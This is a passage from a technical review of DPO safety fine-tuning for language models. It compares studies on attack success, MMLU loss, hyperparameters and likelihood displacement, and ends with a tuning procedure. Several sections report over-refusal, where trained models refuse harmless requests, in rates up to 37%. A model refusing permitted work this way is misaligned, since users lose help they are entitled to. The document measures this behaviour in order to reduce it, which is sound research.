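A base model and its published chat version can differ in several ways at once, because the developer may have used any mixture of instruction data, safety data and preference training. Cherednichenko and Klypa avoided this problem by starting from eight base models and doing the instruction tuning themselves. They gave every model one epoch of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Alpaca's roughly 52,000 instructions and answers, then one epoch of DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with safe answers preferred to unsafe ones. Their results separate the effects of the two stages but can't show whether SFT is necessary, because they did not try DPO without it.

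For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on Malicious Instruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, was 45.7% for the base model, 52.5% after SFT and 3.0% after DPO. The base model over-refused on 3.5% of the XSTest prompts, so the rise in over-refusal came from DPO, not SFT. DPO also lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.6% to 52.3%. The other models followed broadly the same pattern, but the side effects differed greatly between them.

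| Model | Attack success: base | After SFT | After DPO | Over-refusal: after SFT | After DPO | MMLU: after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 38.9% | 46.2% | 18.4% | 2.7% | 37.4% | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 21.3% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 22.4% | 62.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 52.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 20.2% | 57.6% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 51.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 13.6% | 64.3% | 58.1% |
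| Qwen-3-8B | 3.0% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 23.2% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.4% | 44.7% | 12.3% | 3.3% | 28.5% | 63.9% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.1% | 38.5% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 19.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 41.2% | 53.9% | 15.6% | 5.8% | 25.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% |

DPO made every model much safer than it was after SFT, but every model also refused more harmless requests. The size of one effect did not predict the size of the other. Mistral NeMo had both the highest attack success rate after DPO and the highest over-refusal, so its extra refusals were largely of harmless requests. Small differences between models on XSTest mean little because the figures are based on 100 prompts, which gives a rate of 20% a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

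The effect on knowledge, as measured by MMLU, also varied. Qwen-3's score did not fall, while DeepSeek-7B's dropped to 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only forgotten facts would score about 25%, so DeepSeek-7B had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form at least some of the time. Training settings, such as the high learning rate in these runs, may have caused part of the drop.

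An additional table in Cherednichenko and Klypa's paper contains figures that are not usable. It gives AlpacaEval helpfulness scores for models trained on HH-RLHF instead of PKU-SafeRLHF. For DPO, all eight scores equal the corresponding PKU-SafeRLHF scores multiplied by 0.88, to two decimal places. The table's three other methods follow the same pattern, with multipliers of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.92. Separate training runs would not produce constant ratios across eight different models. The problem affects a side comparison, and the paper's main results agree in direction with other work. The main results are still worth repeating independently, which the published code and data should make feasible.

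### Why helpful data made the models less safe

SFT on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary tasks such as summarising, reasoning and creative writing, raised the attack success rate of all eight models on all four sets of harmful requests in the study. Cherednichenko and Klypa don't explain why, but their helpfulness scores fit the idea that seven of the base models had been too unhelpful to do much harm. On ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, SFT raised those seven models' scores from 2.7–3.1 out of 5 to 4.2–4.4.

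Qwen-3 needs a different explanation because its helpfulness score was already 4.2 before SFT and rose only to 4.3. Its attack success rate on Malicious Instruct still rose from 3.0% to 29.0%, while its over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 15.7% to 1.7%. Qwen-3 had apparently learned to refuse during pre-training, and SFT on examples that almost always comply weakened that tendency. A developer who fine-tunes a cautious model on harmless data for an unrelated purpose could weaken its refusals in the same way without noticing.

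Instruction tuning does not always have this effect. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which follows several model families through their training stages, instruction tuning lowered attack success and raised over-refusal. The difference probably comes from the instruction data, since many developers now include refusals in theirs and Alpaca has few. "After SFT" is therefore a poor description of a starting model without details of the data.

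The starting model also determines which preference pairs are available. *How I Aligned Your Model* built DPO pairs from the answers of a fine-tuned chat model, Apertus-8B-Instruct, and used no harmful answers from other models. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair, because the model never complied and so never produced an answer to reject. For harmless prompts, the preferred answer was a helpful one and the rejected answer was an unnecessary refusal. If a model already refuses well, DPO on its own answers can do little more for safety, but it may be able to reduce over-refusal.

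### A loss that uses the model's current preference

Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss, Suan, whose main term compares the two answers' current probabilities instead of their changes since the start of training:

loss = −log σ(log π(preferred response) − log π(rejected response) + τ) + β · penalty

With τ = 1, the chosen value, the push on a pair has a weight of 0.98 when the harmful answer is still about 150 times more likely than the safe one, 0.27 when the two are equally likely, and 0.002 when the safe answer is 150 times more likely. In the earlier shoplifting example, DPO's weight had already dropped to 0.38 while the instructions were still 150 times more likely than the refusal.

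The penalty adds up log cosh(½ · log-ratio) over the two responses. It is zero when a response has the same probability as under the reference model and grows as the probability moves away in either direction. Because it treats each response separately, it penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability below its reference value even if the gap between the responses is growing, which DPO does not do.

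On Llama-3.1-8B, Suan had a higher attack success rate than DPO on Malicious Instruct (9.9% versus 3.0%) but a lower over-refusal rate on XSTest (6.2% versus 20.2%). Its MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.1%. Suan over-refused less than DPO on all eight models, but it was less safe on Malicious Instruct on all of them except Mistral NeMo.

### Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters

The smallest model in this literature is probably OPT-350M, which Pant trained on HH-RLHF in three ways: SFT on the preferred answers, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. Because GPU time was limited, Pant used LoRA and ran SFT for two epochs and DPO for one. The base model and the three trained versions answered the same 50 provocative prompts and 50 ordinary ones, in at most 50 tokens each.

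| Training | Harmless answers | Average score, provocative prompts | Helpful answers | Average score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | −2.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | −1.15 |

Pant's abstract describes the combined model as the best on every metric, but SFT alone produced more harmless answers. The harmlessness results are weak evidence either way. The gap between 48% and 44% is two answers out of 50, and the gap between the base model and DPO is three. The average scores on provocative prompts differ by at most 0.16, on a scale that runs from about −10 to 3. The gains in helpfulness are much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

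The scoring also weakens the safety results. Pant chose the reward model's cut-offs by inspecting examples, and counted responses to provocative prompts as harmless if they scored −3 or above and responses to ordinary prompts as helpful if they scored above −2. "Harmless" therefore means something close to "of passable quality". The reward model was also trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset used to train the language model, so it may share that dataset's flaws. Pant notes that the base model gave some empty or irrelevant answers, which distorted its scores. The experiment shows that a model with 350 million parameters can learn to answer more helpfully from these data, but it doesn't establish whether DPO makes such a model safer.

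Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report a more informative failure in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. After SFT on general instructions, their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests. They tried DPO three times over two generations of the model, using different preference pairs each time: pairs from a public corpus, pairs that set a good refusal against the model's own harmful answer, and about 28,000 pairs from other developers. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests.

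The second attempt is the most instructive because it succeeded by the usual training measures. After 153 steps with β = 0.1, the model gave the refusal the higher implicit reward in nearly every training pair, with an average margin of 1.03. It still refused none of the 16 harmful requests held back for testing. With so small a sample, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 17%, which would still be far from success.

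The logged rewards show how this can happen. The implicit reward of the refusals had risen by 0.85 on average. Dividing by β gives a rise of 8.5 in log-probability, which makes a typical refusal about 5,000 times more likely than before. If a refusal started with a one-in-a-billion chance, a 5,000-fold increase would make no visible difference. Menezes and colleagues add that training scores complete answers, whereas behaviour depends on which token the model picks first. Much of the gain may have come from the model learning to continue a refusal once it had begun, while remaining very unlikely to begin one.

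SFT on refusals then succeeded where DPO had failed. The team trained the model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, and 1,700 general examples. The trained model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The general examples were important, since an earlier version trained with far fewer refused half of the harmless requests in a smaller test.

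This result shows that instruction tuning alone may not prepare a model for safety DPO. If the model almost never refuses, it probably needs to learn from examples of refusals first, and a developer should test whether it refuses when generating freely instead of relying on the margin. DPO might still work on a model of this size. The second attempt was short, and Cherednichenko and Klypa, using a learning rate 200 times higher, got large effects from DPO on models that had seen few refusals in SFT.

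### Size compared with model family

Kim and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes, applying SafeDPO to models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Before SafeDPO, each model went through SFT on Alpaca instructions and then on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They used the same settings at every size.

| Starting model | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 96.4% | 4.4 |
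| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 95.5% | 4.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 97.2% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 97.9% | 4.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 97.0% | 7.6 |

The harmless ratio hardly changes with size, which is encouraging for small models and makes it unlikely that DPO failed on Manacá because small models cannot learn to refuse. But the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and a model could score close to 100% by refusing everything. Kim and colleagues measured over-refusal only for the 7-billion-parameter model and did not run ordinary DPO at the other sizes. The helpfulness score suggests that the largest model kept more of its usefulness, but a single 13-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a trend.

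*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) applied identical DPO training to three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. All three became safer in a similar way. The 3-billion-parameter model improved fastest at first, but it handled harmful requests it had not seen in training worse than Llama-3.1-8B did, across every jailbreak method in the study. A small model may quickly learn superficial features of the training prompts and generalise less. But Ministral-8B, which is as large as Llama-3.1-8B, had the same weakness, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

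Across the eight models in Cherednichenko and Klypa's study, the loss in MMLU score after DPO varied more by family than by size. The largest model, Mistral NeMo with 12 billion parameters, lost 1.2 percentage points. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon3 lost 2.3 points, OLMo-3 6.8 and DeepSeek 11.5. Below 3 billion parameters, training history also seems to matter more than size. In tests by Menezes and colleagues, two published chat models from the Tucano family, with 1.1 and 2.4 billion parameters, refused 15.1% and 14.7% of harmful requests. A newer Tucano model with 1.5 billion parameters, built on Qwen3, refused 70.6%.

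A proper test of the effect of model size would give several models from one family the same SFT and DPO, then measure over-refusal and resistance to unfamiliar attacks as well as responses to ordinary harmful requests. None of these studies did this. A developer choosing between a 3-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model can expect DPO to reduce plainly harmful answers in both, but still has little basis for predicting the side effects.

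### Starting models that test alike

Two models with the same architecture, size and test scores can respond differently to DPO. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrated this in *Similar Models Learn Differently* with OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from partway through pre-training. They made six copies of a snapshot at 49 billion tokens and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All six then received the same SFT, which included examples of refusals.

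After SFT, the web copy and the safety copy scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The team then ran the same DPO on both with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which reward general helpfulness. This kind of training tends to reduce refusals. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. On the unsafe prompts of XSTest, it fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively.

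The order of the text also mattered. Two further copies were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The refusal rate on XSTest fell by 34.8 points for the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 50.7 points for the other. The contrast between web and safety text also appeared in Pythia-1B, an unrelated model, although its copies did not start from equal refusal rates.

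The safety copy kept a general tendency to refuse. It also refused more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The protection also shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of all pre-training. It was about 9 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others, 3 points after 504 billion, and about half a point after 4 trillion. Most small open models of 2026 were trained on trillions of tokens, so adding this little safety text at the end of pre-training would do little for them. The experiments used DPO for helpfulness, and nobody has yet shown whether the last pre-training data also affect how much a model gains from DPO on safety pairs.

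## How sensitive the result is to training settings

Training the same model with different settings can produce even larger differences than those between the OLMo-2-1B copies, which diverged despite identical DPO training. The choice of settings can determine whether the model answers sensibly or writes nonsense. The main settings are β, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the batch size and, with LoRA, the rank (the width of the thin matrices).

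Published runs differ widely in all of these settings except β. The table compares the original DPO paper with three studies that used safety data. The batch size for Kim and colleagues is based on the assumption that all 16 of their GPUs trained in parallel on 8 pairs each.

| Study | Weights trained | β | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO paper | All | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | – |
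| Kim and colleagues | All | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | Three passes over about 27,000 pairs, or 630 updates |
| *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* | LoRA or QLoRA, rank 16 | – | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 700 updates, or 11,200 pairs |
| Cherednichenko and Klypa | QLoRA, rank 16 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 | One pass over about 27,000 pairs, or up to 3,400 updates |

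### β

With a smaller β, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss must move further apart before a preference pair stops having much effect on training. For the gradient weight to fall to 0.08, they must be 250 apart at β = 0.01, compared with 25 at β = 0.1. If the whole gap of 250 came from lowering the probability of a 100-token rejected answer, each token would become about 12 times less likely on average. Changes that large would probably also affect harmless answers, because the same weights produce them.

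Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β on Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.01, the lowest value they tried, the quality of the DPO model's answers collapsed. The attack success rate is uninformative in that case, and a developer who tuned β using only that rate could choose the broken model.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also cite *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) as showing that DPO does best with β around 0.1 and worse near 0.01 or above 1. The results in that paper are rather different. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained three small models on UltraFeedback, using each model's own SFT version as the reference. The table gives the models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

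| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate | 5.5 |

The best value of beta was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu and Qwen. At 0.1, DPO did not improve Qwen. The exact optimum is uncertain, because with about 800 test prompts a win rate of 16% has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. The drop in performance at low values is clearer. Tulu fell below its starting score at 0.01 and produced degenerate text at 0.005, as Qwen did at 0.001. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.01 fits this pattern, but these results are inconsistent with 0.1 being the best value in general.

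Liu and colleagues tested β values of 1 and above only when the reference was a different, stronger model, and the best value then depended on which model that was. Mistral-7B did best at 1.0 (20.3%) with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, but with Llama-3-70B-Instruct it did best at 0.01 and worst at 1.0. Tulu did best at 1.0 with the Llama reference, but with the Mistral reference it degenerated at 0.1 and below and never beat its starting score. The β that works for one pair of models may therefore not suit another.

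All these scores measure how well a model follows ordinary instructions. A β of 0.01 that makes a model more helpful when trained on UltraFeedback could make it refuse too often when trained on safety pairs.

### Why β does not fix the distance from the reference model

DPO applies β only to the answers in the preference pairs, not to text the model generates. How far the model moves from its starting point therefore also depends on everything else that affects the number and size of its training updates.

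The optimiser weakens the effect of β further. Adam and RMSProp, the usual choices, divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels the constant factor of β in the DPO gradient. At the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, runs with β at 0.01 and at 0.5 therefore take practically the same steps. They diverge only as the log-ratios separate. When the log-ratios differ by 5, the weight is 0.49 with a β of 0.01, 0.38 with 0.1 and 0.08 with 0.5. A short run at a low learning rate may end before β has made much difference.

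β also acts on whole answers, which can hide extreme changes to single tokens. Liu and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that a small set of tokens changed far more than the rest, especially at low β. The token that lost the most was the one that ends an answer. Mistral's answers accordingly grew from an average length of 205 to 359 at its best β. In a long answer, a huge change to one token barely registers in the sum over all of them, but it can be enough to stop the model from finishing properly.

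Experiments differ on how well β controls drift from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. The final KL divergence clearly depended on β, but the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same values. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that changing β in DPO or SafeDPO did not predictably limit drift. Their learning rate was 400 times that of the Pythia runs, although it applied to LoRA matrices rather than the full weights. At best, then, β predicts which of two otherwise identical runs will drift further, and a developer who needs to know how far a model has drifted has to measure it.

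Another approach is to adjust β during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this separately for each pair, by estimating how the model would behave under a slightly higher and a slightly lower β. The estimate needs no extra training run, because the formula for the best policy implies that

π_best at β/λ ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) · (π_best at β)^λ

In the earlier shoplifting example, a reward difference of 0.3 multiplied the odds of declining by 20 at β = 0.1. Setting λ to one third gives the best policy at β = 0.3, where the odds are multiplied by the cube root of 20, the 2.7 found before. For a language model, the method approximates this by averaging the scores that the trained model and the reference give to each possible next token. Developers could use the same averaging to preview the effect of a higher β from a finished run, but only roughly,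 because the identity holds for ideal policies and real training falls short of them.

### Learning rate and batch size

With Adam, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the sum of the learning rates over all updates is a crude limit on how much any weight can change. If the rate averages half its peak, this limit is about 0.0003 for the runs of Kim and colleagues and about 0.34 for those of Cherednichenko and Klypa, roughly a thousand times as much. The amounts of training were very different, though this comparison exaggerates the difference because the second figure applies to LoRA's thin matrices, which normally need a higher learning rate than full weights.

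All three safety studies in the table used a single learning rate for DPO, so none of them isolates its effect. The closest comparison comes from two of the teams, which trained models with SafeDPO on the same dataset at different learning rates. SafeDPO's inventors used 1 × 10⁻⁶, and their reward model rated the resulting models as more helpful than the SFT model. Cherednichenko and Klypa used 2 × 10⁻⁴, which badly damaged their models. Gemma-2-9B's helpfulness score on AlpacaEval fell from 4.4 to 2.1 out of 5 and its accuracy on MMLU from 64.3% to 33.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell from 4.4 to 3.1 and from 57.6% to 47.5%. SafeDPO was probably especially vulnerable to the high learning rate because its safety margin Δ makes training continue to push safe and unsafe responses apart for longer.

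Ordinary DPO at the same high rate did less damage, but it still lowered the AlpacaEval score of all eight models, by between 0.03 and 0.79 points. In the one DPO answer the paper prints in full, the model refuses to explain a harmless virtual virus and repeats its first two sentences word for word.

A learning rate can also be too low for the length of the run. When Kim and colleagues added Δ to DPO on the harmlessness ranking, the helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 3.4 and the harmless ratio also rose, although Δ does not change which answers are marked as preferred. The model trained without Δ had probably learned much less than it could have from the same labels, and a higher learning rate or more passes might have produced some of the same gain.

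The batch size is the number of pairs averaged into each update. One mislabelled pair contributes an eighth of an update at a batch size of 8, but less than a hundredth at 128. A larger batch also means fewer updates. One pass over 27,000 pairs takes about 3,400 updates at a batch size of 8 and about 210 at 128. If a developer changes the batch size but keeps the learning rate and the number of passes, how far the model's weights move in total also changes, so a fair test of batch size would retune the learning rate for each.

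### Number of passes

More training moves the model further from the reference, and beyond some point, which can come early, the answers get worse. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models on 92,000 pairs for one pass, with a batch size of 128. At several checkpoints, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With a low β, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the pass, or about 180 updates, and then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those updates.

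The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. Small models also relied more on answer length, a simple feature that separates many preferred answers from rejected ones. In safety pairs, a word such as "kill" in the prompt might play the same role, although the Pythia experiments did not test this. The team found a similar rise and fall with Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. That dataset includes harmlessness comparisons, but GPT-4 again judged overall preference rather than safety.

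A simple curve described the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the win rate roughly follows

d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each model size. The curve rises, peaks and then falls. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact form matters less than the existence of a peak.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data to this relationship. It derives that the achievable improvement grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds a value on the order of log M, further drift brings no gain. More data raises this maximum improvement very slowly, since doubling the comparisons from 27,000 to 54,000 increases √(log M) by only 3%. The formula leaves out constant factors, so a developer can't use it to decide at what KL divergence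 to stop. It does suggest that a larger safety dataset doesn't justify training much further from the reference model.

Other evidence is more favourable to long training. Liu and colleagues trained for three passes, following the recipe used for Zephyr, and the Zephyr paper reported that overfitting did not hurt its model's performance. Liu and colleagues nevertheless picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. At β = 0.1, their models scored slightly higher than the published ones (14.0% against 13.4% for Mistral and 9.4% against 9.2% for Tulu), but differences this small could be due to chance.

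Too little training is also a risk for safety. The Brazilian model Manacá still refused nothing after 153 updates. In the Mila and IBM study, adding more BeaverTails pairs kept improving Mistral-7B-Instruct but made the base model worse, so the right amount depends on the starting model. It also depends on the pairs. Pang and colleagues found that, with identical settings, the loss fell faster and the margins grew larger on UltraFeedback pairs with a wide gap in ratings than on pairs with close ratings. A pair that contrasts a refusal with burglary instructions presumably behaves like the wide-gap pairs, so the number of passes that suits a general dataset may be too many for a safety dataset.

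### LoRA rank

The rank limits how many independent directions a weight matrix can change in. With a rank of 16, a matrix with 4,096 rows can change in at most 16 independent directions. The rank does not limit the size of the change, so a low rank does not prevent drift.

The effect of rank is easy to confuse with the effect of the multiplier α/r, which LoRA applies to the product of its two thin matrices. Here r is the rank and α is a constant the developer chooses. If α stays at 16 while the rank goes from 16 to 64, the multiplier drops from 1 to 0.25, and any difference in the result could come from the smaller multiplier. The Mila and IBM study used rank 16 for DPO with a multiplier of 2, and Cherednichenko and Klypa used rank 16 with a multiplier of 1. Neither varied the rank, so their results give no reason to prefer another value. A developer short of GPU time can reasonably leave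 the rank at 16 and use the runs to test learning rates.

### Two studies, two over-refusal rates

Kim and colleagues found that a model refused 4% of the 250 safe XSTest prompts after DPO on the harmlessness ranking. Cherednichenko and Klypa, who used 100 prompts, found over-refusal rates of 13.6% to 37.4% after DPO on nominally the same safety dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest gap between these results. Someone who read only the first paper would conclude that DPO barely causes over-refusal, whereas the second paper suggests that over-refusal is DPO's main drawback.

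The experiments differ in at least seven ways:

| | Kim and colleagues | Cherednichenko and Klypa |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weights trained | All | QLoRA adapters |
| Starting model | Alpaca-7B, built on Llama 2 | Eight newer base models |
| Data for SFT | Alpaca, then the safety dataset | Alpaca only |
| Pairs for DPO | Every pair, ordered by harmlessness | Safe answers preferred to unsafe ones |
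| Judge of refusals | GPT-5.1, counting partial refusals | Not named |
| XSTest prompts | All 250 safe prompts | 100 of the 250 |

The second paper also describes its settings inconsistently. Its main text says that DPO, SafeDPO and the other baselines used the default settings from their original publications, but its appendix gives a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for all DPO training, which is 200 times the published rate for both DPO and SafeDPO. The claim about default settings may cover only settings such as β and Δ. Either way, the high over-refusal rates come from DPO at an unusually high learning rate and may overstate what a more typical run would produce.

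The choice of pairs could matter just as much. If the harmlessness ranking follows the BeaverTails rule of placing safe advice above bare refusals, training on the full ranking includes some pairs that discourage bare refusals. If a developer keeps only safe–unsafe pairs, those pairs are removed, and a model can fit nearly all the remaining ones by refusing.

Both teams also trained SafeDPO, which has a fixed rule for choosing pairs, so it offers a partial check. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 12.4% in the first study and 15.6% to 20.1% in the second, a much smaller difference than for DPO. The learning rates, models, judges and prompt samples differed just as they did for DPO, so the choice of pairs seems a good candidate to explain the rest of the DPO gap. This is only a hint, because Δ may make SafeDPO cautious at any learning rate, and a model as damaged as the second team's Gemma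 may answer harmless questions with text that a judge does not count as a refusal.

The choice of judge probably does not explain the gap. The first team counted partial refusals, which should have raised its figure, but its figure is lower.

No experiment separates these causes. Four runs from the same starting model would help greatly. Two would train on the full ranking and two on safe–unsafe pairs alone, with one run of each kind at a low learning rate and one at a high learning rate. The same judge would score all four on the complete set of safe prompts.

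### A tuning procedure

The numbers that training software reports by default are poor guides to output quality, whichever setting a developer tunes. In the Pythia experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. Liu and colleagues found that this share stayed between 72% and 77% for Mistral as β varied. The share of pairs in which the model itself gave the better answer a higher probability rose from 50% at β = 0.1 to 70% at β = 0.005, but AlpacaEval scores had already dropped by then.

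The log-probability of the preferred answers can fall during training without anything being wrong. Rafailov and colleagues note that if SFT used those same answers, they resemble samples from the reference model. Over such samples, the average log-ratio between the trained and reference models equals a negative KL divergence. This cannot be positive, so it has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. In their runs, quality improved at first as the log-probability fell, then declined.

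The evidence supports the following order of work. The specific numbers are starting points, not established optima.

1. **Prepare three sets of prompts** that do not overlap with the training data or the final test: harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary requests. Measure the starting model on all three. Size matters here. With 100 prompts per model, a difference between 10% and 15% over-refusal is well within chance, while with 1,000 it is not.
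2. **Sweep the learning rate first**, with β at 0.1 and the batch size, rank and α fixed. Try three or four values, each about three times the last. For LoRA, 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers the published safety runs and leaves room below them. For full training, begin around 5 × 10⁻⁷.
3. **Save checkpoints early**, for example after 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the first pass. At each one, let the model answer all three sets of prompts and record attack success, over-refusal, helpfulness and average length. Read a few dozen answers as well, since repetition and nonsense can pass for safety.
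4. **Measure the distance from the reference model directly.** Take the model's own answers to the ordinary prompts, compute their log-probabilities under both models and average the difference. This estimates the KL divergence that β does not reliably control.
5. **Stop at the earliest checkpoint that meets the safety target** while over-refusal and helpfulness stay within limits set in advance. If attack success has levelled off but over-refusal or the KL divergence is still rising, more training only adds side effects. If no checkpoint meets the target and the answers are still healthy, raise the learning rate or add a pass.
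6. **Only then vary β**, for example 0.05 and 0.3 at the best learning rate. Go down to 0.02 or 0.01 only with close attention to the quality of the answers.
7. **Repeat the chosen run with two or three random seeds**, then use the final test once. Cherednichenko and Klypa report the same Suan configuration on Llama-3.1-8B twice, with over-refusal of 6.2% in one table and 7.0% in another, so a setting that wins by less than a point has not won.

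If over-refusal remains too high at every learning rate that makes the model safe enough, changing the training pairs is more likely to help than changing the settings. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal, trains the model to distinguish between them. Adjusting β can't provide this training signal.

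## What DPO changes inside the model

DPO often makes preferred answers less likely, and whether this is harmful depends on which answers become more likely instead. These shifts do not always appear in sampled answers, and did not with the Manacá model, so researchers also measure the probabilities a model gives to particular texts and the activity of its neurons.

It is easy to conclude too much from these measurements. Training can make a particular harmful text less likely while making a paraphrase of it more likely. If a classifier can detect harmfulness from a model's activations, the information is present, but it may not affect the model's output. Interventions give better evidence of cause because researchers change only one part of the model and observe how its answers change.

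### Why similar answers cause displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the length of the answers. To rule these out, the team trained models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. This shift to the opposite answer was temporary, and by step 25 the largest gains were in other spellings of "no". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the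 probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of it moved to harmless variants such as "yes".

A language model picks its next token by comparing a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the largest dot products are the most likely. DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of their shared meaning cancels out.

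Suppose the vector for "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 3) and "Yes" is (−2, −1), where the first number represents negation. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −2), which has no negation component. The dot product of this difference is −2 with "No", −6 with "Never" and +2 with "Yes". Moving the hidden vector in this direction makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as DPO requires, but also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. The example ignores changes to the token vectors, but real models have a similar geometry. In Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" had length 0.16, while the part at right angles to it had length 3.14.

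For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the same analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If H₊ is the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred response, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected response, then

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

If a refusal has H₊ = (3, 1), pairing it with another refusal whose H₋ is (3, 2) gives a score of 1, and pairing it with instructions whose H₋ is (−1, 4) gives −9. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden vector freely, which is unrealistic, so the score needed an experimental test.

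The team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. The higher a group's CHES scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement. Computing CHES takes one pass through the data and no training, so a developer can check a dataset before using it.

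### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled whether each answer refused or complied. The team preferred a refusal to an answer that complied, and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. They then trained each model for one pass over 85% of the prompts, with β = 0.1.

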